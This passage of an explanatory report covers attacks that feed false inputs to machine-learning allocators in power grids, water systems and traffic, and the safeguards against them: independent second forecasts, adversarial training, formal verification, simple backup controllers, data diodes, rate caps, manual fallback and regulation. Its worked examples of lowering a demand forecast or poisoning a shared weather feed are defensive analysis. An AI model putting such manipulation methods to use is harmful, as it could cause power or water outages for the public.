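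Planning also did more to limit harm in some attacks than in others. Braham had a usable backup and a full tower. In Norway, the river happened to be large enough. Manual operation worked in Ukraine and Minnesota because staff could still reach the equipment and knew how to run it. If AI takes over more of the daily work and staff lose practice, as CISA fears, the next utility attacked might not recover as quickly.

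### A scenario for a continent-wide grid

Exercises can test situations that no real attacker has yet created. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada, runs one called GridEx every two years. Utilities respond to simulated attacks in their own control centres and offices, while executives and officials discuss a more extreme scenario.

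In the fictional 2019 executive scenario, an adversary combined cyberattacks with physical attacks on electricity and gas infrastructure in the north-east of the continent, causing widespread, long-lasting power cuts. The organisers assumed that the attacks had succeeded, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how likely such attacks are.

It exposed how much electricity companies depend on other industries during recovery. Gas-fired power stations need working pipelines and repair crews need working telephones, but pipelines and telephone networks need electricity. NERC recommended including gas companies in plans and drills for restoring the grid, coordinating more closely with communications providers, and identifying critical spare parts that companies might share.

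A scenario of widespread destruction is a poor test of how people would respond to a misled allocator. In the 2019 scenario, everyone knew that an attack was under way. If the allocator were given a false forecast, the software would keep running and its orders would look normal, so the hardest task would be recognising that something was wrong. An exercise to test this would have to begin without announcing the attack and include some ordinary forecast errors, so that participants could not assume that every oddity was hostile.

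### What the lack of a public case means

As of 5 December 2026, none of the incidents above is a documented case of an intruder deliberately misleading a machine-learning system that allocates resources in energy, water or transport. The false ride orders in Moscow and San Francisco come closest, but neither attack depended on AI. This section covers only prominent incidents, so a lesser-known case may exist.

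How much should anyone conclude from this silence? A case becomes public only if staff notice that something is wrong, trace it to the allocator's inputs or model, and tell someone who publishes it:

chance of becoming public = chance of detection × chance of tracing the cause × chance of disclosure

The table uses invented probabilities to compare two kinds of attack. The last column assumes that three attacks of each kind happened, each with the same, independent chance of becoming public.

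| Kind of attack | Detection | Tracing | Disclosure | Chance of becoming public | Chance that none of three becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a large blackout | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% | 4% |
| Slightly raises costs | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3% | 91% |

Given these numbers, a lack of reports is good evidence that three large blackouts of this kind have not happened, but only weak evidence against three quiet manipulations. Even if there had been 20 quiet manipulations, there would be a 54% chance that none of them had become known.

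The 2026 incidents show how a case can stall at each step, starting with detection, which is difficult when the displays look normal. In July, CISA warned that hackers had altered PLC programs so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting staff (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to The Hacker News, at least one organisation discovered changed PLC files only after it compared several sites and found that their programs did not match.

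An attack would be harder to trace in a learned allocator than in a PLC. An engineer can compare a PLC's program with a saved copy and find the changed line. To investigate a bad forecast, the engineer would need the exact inputs, the model version and a record of what the model recommended at the time. One expert quoted earlier thinks few utilities could reconstruct such a decision. Forecasts are also often wrong for innocent reasons, so staff may record an attack as an ordinary error and never investigate.

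The British case shows how disclosure can fail. A newspaper revealed the attack about a month after it happened. A government source told the Telegraph that the generator was too small to fall under the mandatory reporting rules. The Irish Times reported that the NCSC is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. Those operators may have had no outages to report, since the operator known to have lost four days of production was unregulated. A company may also stay silent to protect its reputation or an investigation.

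The lack of recorded cases may also be because attackers have had few learned allocators to attack. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. If 100 of them let AI control pumps automatically, another invented figure, and attackers hit 100 systems at random, the chance of hitting at least one AI-controlled system would be about 6%. The lack of cases therefore cannot show that learned allocators resist attack. It also doesn't justify assuming that there have been many hidden attacks, since there would be no cases if nobody had tried.

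The lack of recorded cases is somewhat better evidence that market manipulation hasn't happened than it is for other attacks. Electricity markets record bids and payments, and regulators look for unusual profits, as they did with Enron. If an attacker repeatedly made money from false forecasts, the profits would show up in those records even if the utility never noticed the altered data.

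## Engineering safeguards that limit the damage

When a forecast looks strange, staff rarely know at first whether the cause is an attacker, a faulty sensor or real weather. The most useful safeguards limit the harm in all three cases. A utility can place them at each stage of a decision: the incoming data, the model, the proposed allocation, the commands and the equipment. It also needs a non-AI or manual way of operating in case these safeguards fail.

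### A second forecast

A runtime guard is a simple, separate check that blocks or corrects an allocator's unsafe order before it takes effect. On the three-generator grid, the guard needs only one rule, which is to schedule generation for the higher of the AI model's forecast and one from an independent source.

As before, real demand will be 220 MW, and an attacker has lowered the AI forecast to 190 MW. The independent forecast is 215 MW. The guard uses the higher forecast, and a 3% reserve brings the required capacity to 215 × 1.03, or about 221 MW. Generators A and B can supply only 200 MW, so the operator starts C in time, and nobody loses power. The independent forecast was 5 MW too low, but the operator would have started C with any independent forecast above about 194 MW.

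| Case | True demand (MW) | AI forecast (MW) | Second forecast (MW) | Capacity required (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker lowers the AI forecast | 220 | 190 | 215 | 221 | C runs, and demand is met |
| Both forecasts use the same corrupted weather feed | 220 | 190 | 192 | 198 | C stays off, and demand exceeds capacity by 20 MW |
| No attack, second forecast slightly high | 190 | 190 | 196 | 202 | C runs unnecessarily |
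| Attacker raises the AI forecast | 190 | 230 | 188 | 237 | C runs unnecessarily |

The guard fails in the second case because the forecasts are not really independent. Two suppliers may use different models but buy temperature data from the same weather service, so an operator has to trace where each supplier's data comes from. An attacker could also wait for a day when an uncompromised second forecast happens to be too low.

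A crude forecast that uses no weather data, such as demand at the same hour last week, would not depend on the shared feed. If that forecast were 212 MW, the guard would start C despite the corrupted temperatures. But the forecast would be wrong whenever the weather changed sharply, so an operator might use it only to alert staff.

The third case shows the everyday cost. If C cannot run below 30 MW, running it unnecessarily adds $1,500 an hour, plus its startup cost. Always choosing the higher forecast also creates an upward bias, which averages about 2.3 MW if the two forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 MW.

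In the fourth case, the attacker can no longer cause a shortage but can still waste money. With a third forecast, the guard could use the middle value instead of the highest. A single false forecast then could not push the result outside the range of the two honest ones, but an attacker who corrupted two forecasts could still control the result.

### Training a model to resist false inputs

Adversarial training protects the model itself. Ordinary training minimises the average error on past data. Adversarial training instead solves:

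minimise over the model's settings: the average over past cases of the largest error that an allowed alteration can cause

A demand forecaster might be trained against changes of up to two degrees in each input temperature. In each round of training, a program searches for the most damaging change within that limit and adjusts the model to forecast well despite it.

Adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) tested a network that sorts small images into ten categories. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on altered images from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The size of the trade-off could be quite different for a model that forecasts demand.

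Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose an ordinary forecaster has an average error of 1.6% on honest data and 10% under attack, roughly like one of the Swiss networks, while a hardened version has errors of 2.3% and 4%. Judged by average error alone, the hardened version would be better only if attacks affected more than about 10% of hours. But a single 10% error can cause a power cut, while many errors of 2.3% may cause none, so a grid operator could reasonably choose the hardened version even if attacks were rare.

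A power-flow surrogate may lose less accuracy. Giraud and colleagues first trained their voltage-predicting networks for accuracy, then added penalties for the worst possible breaches of voltage, current and generator limits. They report that this did not reduce predictive performance. However, the training does not protect against false inputs, only unsafe outputs. If the surrogate receives a false demand of 190 MW when actual demand is 220 MW, a valid dispatch for 190 MW will still leave customers short.

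Adversarial training also fails when an attacker uses alterations beyond those the model was trained on. It does not remove poisoned records from the training data either.

### Proving what a neural network can do

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. For example, the task might be to prove that a network's output never exceeds 15 when the output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and x lies between −10 and 10.

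Each term can reach 10, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 20, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range at zero. A different term is zero in each half, so the output cannot exceed 10 in either, which proves the claim.

α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to much larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the tool calculates simple linear bounds on the output and splits the input range wherever those bounds are inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains that an attempt to prove an AI-controlled system will stay within a given set of conditions can return true, false or unknown. An unknown answer leaves the operator without a guarantee, although the network may still be safe.

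Giraud and colleagues used the verifier to run a series of yes-or-no checks to find how large a violation could be. For example, if the verifier proves that violations never exceed 8 MW but finds one of 5 MW, the worst violation is between 5 and 8 MW. Further checks narrow the range.

The largest test grid had 793 connection points, 88 generators and 503 loads. The paper describes its work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large surrogates that use the full power-flow equations, which applies to the design that predicts voltages. For the design that predicts generator settings, the method could verify only limits at the generators, because a separate program calculates the rest of the network's condition.

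A "verified" surrogate can still break limits. The proof gives a ceiling on the violations, and that ceiling can be too high for safe use. With the extra penalties in training, the generator design's ceiling for voltage violations at generators was zero, to one decimal place, only on the 118-point grid. On the other grids it was higher, at most 10% of nominal voltage. A voltage that far outside its permitted range could be a serious problem.

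The guarantees also cover only loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, on the grid layout used in the calculations. A utility would need another check when demand is unusually high or crews have taken a line out of service. The 88 generators are also far fewer than the roughly 2,000 generating units on MISO's grid.

### Checking the allocation before it becomes an order

A utility can also check each answer as the model produces it. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes surrogates with repair or completion layers, extra calculation steps that turn a neural network's answer into one that satisfies the problem's constraints. In the earlier example, a surrogate proposed 101 MW from A, 100 MW from B and 19 MW from C. A repair step would reduce A to its 100 MW limit and raise C to 20 MW. This stops an adversarial input from producing an impossible dispatch, but it takes extra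 computation and cannot detect a false demand figure.

A valid allocation may still leave little room for unexpected changes. An operator could use Chevalier and Wheeler's method to find how much demand would have to change before the running generators could no longer cope, and reject a schedule with too small a margin. It is hard to prove that no smaller change would cause harm. On a grid with only 14 points, a commercial solver working on the attack problem alone found the right answer, but after an hour it still could not rule out smaller changes of any size. Chevalier and Wheeler developed their two-sided calculation to get around this problem.

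Operators could also move production away from equipment that may be compromised. *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations* (Sohag, Dina and Wollega, 2026) adds a risk charge to each generator's cost, based on the mistakes an intrusion detector makes. On the three-generator grid, a $60 per MWh charge on B would make it look more expensive than C. With 190 MW of demand and C already running, the operator would use C instead of B, at an extra real cost of $4,500 an hour. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms about B.

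Sohag and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining the detector reduced total cost by at most 0.2% on one dataset and 0.07% on another. That total included the artificial risk charges, and the program kept the lowest-cost result from 100 rounds, or the starting result if none was lower. The reported cost therefore could not increase, and the reductions do not show that the grid became safer.

### A simple controller that can take over

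The Simplex design deals with a controller that is too complex for engineers to trust fully. It adds a simple, trusted controller and a switch between the two. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example: its secondary flight controller used control rules from the older 747. The switch follows one principle:

accept the complex controller's command only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards

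The tank from earlier sections holds 6,000 cubic metres above its safe minimum, and the town normally uses 500 cubic metres an hour. Suppose use can rise to 800, the pump takes an hour to start, and the switch checks the level every 15 minutes. In the worst case, the town uses 800 × 1.25 = 1,000 cubic metres before the pump delivers any water, so the simple controller must take over while at least that much remains above the minimum. At normal use, starting with a full tank, the AI could leave the pump off for ten hours before the controller took over.

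The simple second controller protects the town if the learned controller makes bad decisions, whatever the reason. It fails if both controllers read the same false tank level, so the simple one needs its own sensor, such as a float switch wired directly to the pump. The utility has to maintain the second controller and accept that it will sometimes interrupt efficient schedules that would have been safe.

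Unit commitment is harder to protect this way. By the time demand approaches 200 MW, it is too late to start generator C. The switch has to act hours earlier based on a forecast, which brings back the problem of finding an independent forecast.

The simple controller also has to perform better than the complex one does under attack. At the simulated Cologne junction, switching to the fixed timing plan at the first sign of false reports from one road would have lengthened the average wait, although it might have been fairer to drivers on the other roads.

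### Limits on commands

Operators can keep an AI system from sending harmful commands by giving it no route to the equipment. A data diode is a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction, for example by having a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. Operational data can reach the AI, but an attacker who takes over the AI cannot send anything back through the diode.

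With a diode, the AI can only advise unless the utility builds a separate route for commands, and the receiving side cannot ask for lost data to be resent. A diode also does not stop false measurements from going out or staff from accepting bad advice. The exported data needs protection too. CISA warns that a central store of operational data can help attackers plan a more targeted attack.

A diode is also useless if another connection bypasses it. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Forescout research which found that OT often shares network segments with other equipment. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm, as saying that some old systems cannot be isolated without serious operational problems.

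Where an allocator must send commands automatically, a cap can limit how quickly it changes the load. With a cap of 50 MW a minute, the platform with 100,000 chargers described earlier would need 14 minutes to add its 700 MW, which would give the grid operator time to find more supply or disconnect the platform. The chargers or a separate gateway must enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the platform could remove a cap set there.

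The same cap would slow an uncompromised platform in an emergency. If the grid suddenly lost 600 MW of supply, the platform could cut only 50 MW of demand in the first minute. A cap on speed alone also lets an attacker make a large change gradually, so the operator needs a limit on the total as well.

Random delays in the chargers have a similar effect. British rules require most new home and workplace chargers to wait, by default, a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a scheduled change. With these delays, the 147,000 chargers that could trigger load shedding in the British grid model would add about 103 MW a minute instead of 1,029 MW at once.

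The average wait is five minutes, which hardly matters to someone charging a car overnight. But the full load arrives within ten minutes, so delays do not prevent a local line from overloading if cheap electricity or a false discount lasts two hours. An attacker who can change a charger's software may also be able to remove the delay. The chargers an attacker would most like to control are those that help to stabilise the grid's frequency, and these cannot be delayed because they must respond within seconds.

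### Removing the worst outcome physically

Consequence-driven engineering assumes that a capable attacker will eventually get past the other defences. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method that starts with the few outcomes an organisation could not tolerate. Engineers using it work out what an attacker would have to control to cause each outcome, then change the equipment or process so that the attack can no longer cause it.

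Imagine that the Norwegian dam had a gate that could release 30,000 litres a second into the river below, which can carry about 20,000. A steel stop that prevents the gate from opening beyond half its capacity would limit the flow to about 15,000, whatever command the gate received. But the operator might need the full opening during a real flood, and someone would then have to go to the dam and remove the stop.

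On the three-generator grid, the worst outcome is a 20 MW shortage while C starts. If C takes four hours to start, an 80 MWh battery that can supply 20 MW would cover the gap. The allocator must not be able to use that energy for anything else, or an attacker could get it to drain the battery before the peak. A cheaper option is to contract with a factory to switch off 20 MW by hand when the operator calls.

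Physical safeguards usually protect equipment first and customers second. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line prevents the line from overheating, but it may cut power to a town. Automatic protection can also enlarge a disturbance, as it did in Britain's 2019 power cut. Many modern relays are computers, so engineers have to consider whether an attacker could change the relays' settings.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a company that sells security training. Only 29% said their recovery planning included consequence-driven engineering or the broader practice of cyber-informed engineering, and only 23% said their safety assessments included cyber risks to OT.

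### Is there time for a person to decide?

Human approval helps only if the reviewer has enough time and independent information to recognise a bad order. The table applies the time limits from earlier sections.

| Decision | Time before serious harm | Can a person approve it? | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a sudden loss of supply | Seconds | No | Automatic frequency response, then load shedding |
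| Changing traffic signals | About six minutes in the earlier example | A new timing plan, but not every green light | A stored timing plan |
| Committing power stations | Hours, minus the time they take to start | Yes | A conventional optimiser with an independent forecast |
| Scheduling pumps | 12 hours in the earlier example | Yes | Float switches, then staff at the pumps |

A power station's start-up time limits how long staff have to correct a schedule. If the operator publishes a schedule at noon for a peak at 6 pm and C takes four hours to start, staff have only until 2 pm to notice that C is missing. After that, they need imports, a battery or customers who can reduce demand.

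Approval also takes labour. California's grid operator receives about 700 outage requests a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 58 hours of staff time, or more than seven eight-hour shifts. One-minute reviews would save most of that labour but might leave reviewers little time to question the AI's analysis. CISA warns that mistaken alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further human errors. A utility could instead have staff review only decisions that pass a threshold, such as leaving a large generator off when two forecasts disagree.

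### Running by hand

If an AI forecast becomes unreliable, the operator can usually return to a conventional forecast and optimiser while the control system keeps working. Staff have to run equipment by hand only if they lose the control system too. A utility that retires its conventional software when it adopts AI loses that easier fallback.

The best available evidence on manual operation is a SANS survey of 696 industrial security practitioners, published in November 2026. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that this 15% chose "fully capable", while 34% chose "partially capable" and 40% did not know.

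The large share of "don't know" answers is better evidence that organisations have not tested manual operation than that they cannot do it, so the survey does not show that 85% of sites would fail. The figure could be different for power and water utilities, because the respondents came from industry in general. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell products for monitoring industrial networks.

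An earlier survey was more encouraging. In 2023, the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. The two results are compatible, since a team can complete a short exercise without being able to work that way for days.

Staffing is one reason. If a water utility has 30 pumping stations that each need a visit every eight hours, and a visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, it needs 60 hours of work a day, or about eight people on eight-hour shifts. A crew of five could manage for a day with overtime, but probably not for a week. Losing experienced people would make this harder. Hinton reports that 68% of respondents to the 2026 survey said losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

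Forty-eight hours may also be too short. Hinton reports that systems were down for eight to 30 days in 31% of ransomware incidents and for one to three months in another 11%. Staff also have to discover an attack before they can switch to a fallback. Only 41% of all incidents were discovered within 24 hours, and the tank in the earlier example would fall to its safe minimum after 12 hours.

Senior executives were more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT, and 62% expected to do this by running temporarily on manual controls. Zorz contrasts this with the practitioners' doubts, but the practitioners were asked about losing central control of the plant, which is more serious than losing office IT. SANS also did not say how many executives took part.

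Practising recovery should help, although the evidence for how much is weak. Among organisations that tested their recovery plans every year and fully included OT in their wider continuity planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are based on estimates, not measured recovery times, and organisations that test regularly may also have more money and staff.

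A utility that uses AI can test both fallbacks separately. It can operate without the AI one day a month and, less often, have crews run selected sites without central control. The monthly test would give up about 3% of the savings from AI. Staff should begin the manual exercise at a quiet time and keep the control system ready, because a mistake during practice can itself interrupt the supply.

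## Standards, laws and evidence of safety

A utility that has installed a runtime guard and practised its fallback still has to convince regulators and customers that its allocator is safe enough to use. Assurance means justified confidence, based on evidence an outsider can check. Compliance, or meeting the written requirements of a law or standard, provides some of that evidence, and testing provides more. But an allocator can comply with every rule on passwords and record-keeping, pass a thousand tests, and still act on a false weather forecast if none of the tests included one.

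A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument's assumptions must be explicit.

### A safety case for an AI dispatcher

Suppose the operator of the three-generator grid wants to use an AI forecast to help decide whether generator C runs. A very short safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A low forecast will cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years |
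| Argument | The guard uses the higher of two forecasts, so customers lose power only if both are too low |
| Evidence | Tests of both forecasts on past data, attempts to mislead the AI forecast, and timed drills in starting C |
| Assumption | The two forecasts do not fail together |
| Limits of use | Normal grid layout, with C available to start within four hours |

A clean operating record would not be enough to support the claim. If failures are independent and equally likely every day, and none occurs in n days, the operator can be 95% confident that the daily chance of failure is below about 3/n. A thousand days without a failure would therefore show only that the average rate is below about one failure a year. The operator would need about 30 years without a failure to support a claim of at most one every ten years on average.

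The argument about the guard depends on two forecasts failing independently. If each is dangerously low on one day in 100, both will be too low on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if both use the same weather feed, corrupting it would make them fail together. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail under attack, so a reviewer should ask for evidence of it, such as a drill that feeds false temperatures into the shared source. Someone also has to repeat the check whenever a supplier changes where it buys its data.

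Safety cases can give false confidence. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found serious errors in its safety case. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A utility could make the same mistake by assuming an allocator is secure because no attacks on it are known.

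### Guidance from nine agencies

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its eight partner agencies sets out four principles for AI in operational technology (OT): understand AI, consider whether the OT needs it, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. In its summary, the NSA (2025) tells operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. Under the full guidance, operators should first check whether an established tool already meets the need.

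CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice. Where AI does change control logic, operators should define triggers for a person to step in, such as a safety threshold or a reading from an alternative sensor.

The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but they leave the numbers to each operator. On the three-generator grid, the operator could set the threshold at a forecast error of 3%, the size of the reserve. But the operator can measure the error only after demand arrives, and an attacker who corrupts the forecast for a single important day would leave no earlier errors to notice. A threshold based on disagreement with an independent forecast could be checked before demand arrives.

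Some of the most practical advice concerns contracts and records. Operators should ask suppliers to disclose where a product contains AI, to report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and to let operators switch AI features off. Operators should also log the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity from those of people and other machines, which would make a bad schedule easier to trace.

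These recommendations are all voluntary. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, that AI systems may not meet the safety standards infrastructure requires, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. A utility could follow every recommendation and still have no recognised certificate to show a regulator.

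The guidance refers operators to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is also voluntary and covers AI in general. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a more specific Cyber AI Profile, which deals separately with securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks carried out with AI. The profile is also general and sets no limits for a dispatcher or a pump scheduler.

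### Why learned models fit industrial standards poorly

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the basic standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Engineers identify each hazard, decide how much they must reduce its risk, and give the protective function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 3 requires fewer than one per 10 million hours.

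By the 3/n rule, proving this from operation alone would take about 34 years at level 1 and 3,400 years at level 3. Engineers therefore rely heavily on how they developed the software. They trace each requirement to a piece of the design, then to code and tests. They can't do this for a neural network because no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Formal verification can fill part of the gap, but only for the properties and range of inputs it covers. The 2010 edition of the standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

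Designers usually keep the learned model out of the safety function. An AI program can schedule a pump while a simple, certified device stops the tank from overflowing, so the AI needs no safety integrity level. This works less well for a power grid. If a false forecast leaves a needed generator off, the separate protection disconnects customers, as designed.

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Its four security levels describe the attacker a zone should withstand, from someone who causes harm by accident at level 1 to a well-funded group with industrial expertise at level 4.

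These standards would make it harder to break into a dispatcher or alter its commands. They also require systems to check the form and content of their inputs. But a temperature forecast that is two degrees wrong can come from the genuine supplier, over a secure connection, and look plausible. The security levels do not measure how much such an input can change a model's output.

Updates are a problem under both standards because retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so earlier tests may no longer apply. The nine agencies want operators to update and revalidate their models regularly, so a certificate for one fixed version would soon be out of date.

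### Is a cost-cutting allocator a safety component?

The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding AI-specific law on this subject. Its high-risk category includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document the design, keep logs and allow human oversight. They must also protect against data poisoning and adversarial inputs where appropriate.

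These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

Systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the regulation's preamble, a supplier that has sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. A private utility could therefore install a 2027 design in 2032 without the duties applying.

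Whether they would apply to an allocator depends on the meaning of "safety component". The amended definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. The regulation excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

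On the definition's wording alone, an AI allocator with direct control over supply has a good claim to be a safety component. An AI power dispatcher's purpose is to minimise cost, which favours exclusion, but its failure could endanger people by leaving a city without power in winter. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* dates the start of the new exclusion to August 2028. If that is right, the definition alone will decide such cases for the first eight months.

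The European Commission takes a narrower view in draft guidelines, on which it consulted until June 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that just optimise cost or efficiency. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

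The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing signals | No | Only provides information |
| Monitors grid data for anomalies to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
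| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle core safety |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, with human supervision | No | No direct link to harm |

The last example is hard to defend. The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but considers the link to harm too indirect. Yet for another traffic-control system, it counts gridlock and delays to ambulances as direct risks. A power cut can endanger people in equally ordinary ways, such as by stopping medical equipment at home.

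The exclusion of demand forecasts has a similar weakness, because the separate systems that handle safety may protect the grid by disconnecting customers.

The Commission's approach has a practical advantage. Many forecasts could contribute to a power cut, including weather forecasts that suppliers make for thousands of other users. If all of them counted as safety components, suppliers might have to meet high-risk duties for tools that have little effect on any one grid. A better rule would count a forecast as a safety component only if it changes a schedule automatically or with nominal review.

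The guidelines would not settle the question because, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, they are not legally binding. Freshfields explains that, under the guidelines, suppliers cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into parts, except for separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work. A supplier that combined a forecaster with an automatic dispatcher would therefore find it harder to rely on the exclusion for forecasts.

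### Cybersecurity rules and their thresholds

General cybersecurity law covers much of what the AI Act leaves out. NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, requires organisations in energy, water, transport and other sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers. They must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive mostly exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, though governments can include those whose failure would have serious effects.

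In the United States, companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are stricter for larger facilities. Under criteria that took effect in 2016, a control centre that balances at least 3,000 MW of generation is in the high-impact class. The shared control systems of a power plant of at least 1,500 MW can fall in the medium-impact class, as can an automatic load-shedding scheme of at least 300 MW. Smaller facilities on the high-voltage grid must still meet less strict requirements.

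The same tests apply to AI and conventional software, and they focus on computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. This time limit suits real-time dispatch, but a false day-ahead forecast may do no harm until the following evening. A forecasting system could therefore fall outside the strictest rules even though it determines which power stations are running.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use by making load control an essential service. Existing rules already cover larger grid companies. According to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the threshold is the ability to control at least 300 MW through smart appliances, and regulators could designate companies based abroad.

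The Bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that it returns to the House of Lords on 7 December 2026. The UK government's *Large load controllers* explains that the load-control rules will need secondary legislation even after the Bill passes, and that companies will then have three months after meeting the threshold to notify the regulator. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Large Load Controllers* (2026) sought views until September on the level of security these companies should have to reach.

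The 300 MW threshold is equivalent to about 43,000 home chargers of 7 kW each. One company at the threshold would control far less than the 1,027 MW that started load shedding in the British model without batteries. But four companies with 290 MW each would together exceed that figure, and the rule would not apply to any of them. The danger would be greatest if all four used the same software supplier. The Bill would partly address this by letting regulators designate critical suppliers.

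### Three allocators under the same laws

The table shows how these rules apply to a large grid operator's AI dispatcher, a charging aggregator and a navigation app. The aggregator has 40 staff and a turnover of €8 million, and it controls 50,000 chargers totalling 350 MW.

| Allocator | EU AI Act high-risk duties | NIS2 | US CIP standards | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator's dispatcher | Arguable | Yes | Yes for real-time dispatch, less clear for forecasts | Yes, under existing rules |
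| Charging aggregator | Probably not | Not automatically | Generally not | Yes, once the load-control rules take effect |
| Navigation app | Probably not | Unclear | No | Not under the load-control rules |

Standards and laws cover the grid operator best, though most of them concern the security of its computers. The operator could meet the cybersecurity rules without ever showing how its dispatcher responds to a plausible false forecast.

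Whether a law covers the aggregator depends heavily on what the law measures. NIS2 would not automatically apply to it because it employs too few people, but would apply to a charging company with 500 staff and 10 MW. The planned British rule would cover the aggregator but not the charging company. In the United States, a 300 MW load-shedding scheme that protects the grid can fall into the medium-impact class, while a platform that could switch 350 MW of chargers generally falls outside the standards because its equipment is on local networks.

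The navigation app only gives advice, and no government is likely to designate it a critical entity for managing roads. Its owner might count as an operator of an intelligent transport system under NIS2, but that is less clear for an app than for a city's traffic centre. The EU also classes Google Maps as a very large online platform. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems built into such platforms. This supervision does not make the app high-risk, even if it can send thousands of drivers down one street.

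### The dispute over stricter duties

The main argument for stricter duties is that the company choosing the safeguards does not bear most of the harm. An aggregator that saves money by skipping an independent limit on its chargers may lose some customers after an attack, but a million other people could lose power. Voluntary guidance does little to change the incentive to skip such safeguards.

Mandatory reporting could also improve the poor public record of quiet attacks. Business Quarter reports that the British Bill would cover significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately disrupting service. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment in October to help it learn how AI security incidents happen. Neither measure would help if staff mistook a manipulated forecast for an ordinary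 error, so reporting duties work best alongside a duty to keep records of the AI's inputs and outputs.

The first argument against requiring safety cases is that they would burden small utilities most. Suppose a safety case costs $100,000 a year to prepare and maintain. A city utility with a million customers would pay 10 cents per customer, but a town with 5,000 customers would pay $20. If AI pump scheduling saves the town only $30,000 a year, it will give up the AI. That may be reasonable if its old scheduler works well, but the money might have done more for security if spent on removing PLCs from the internet.

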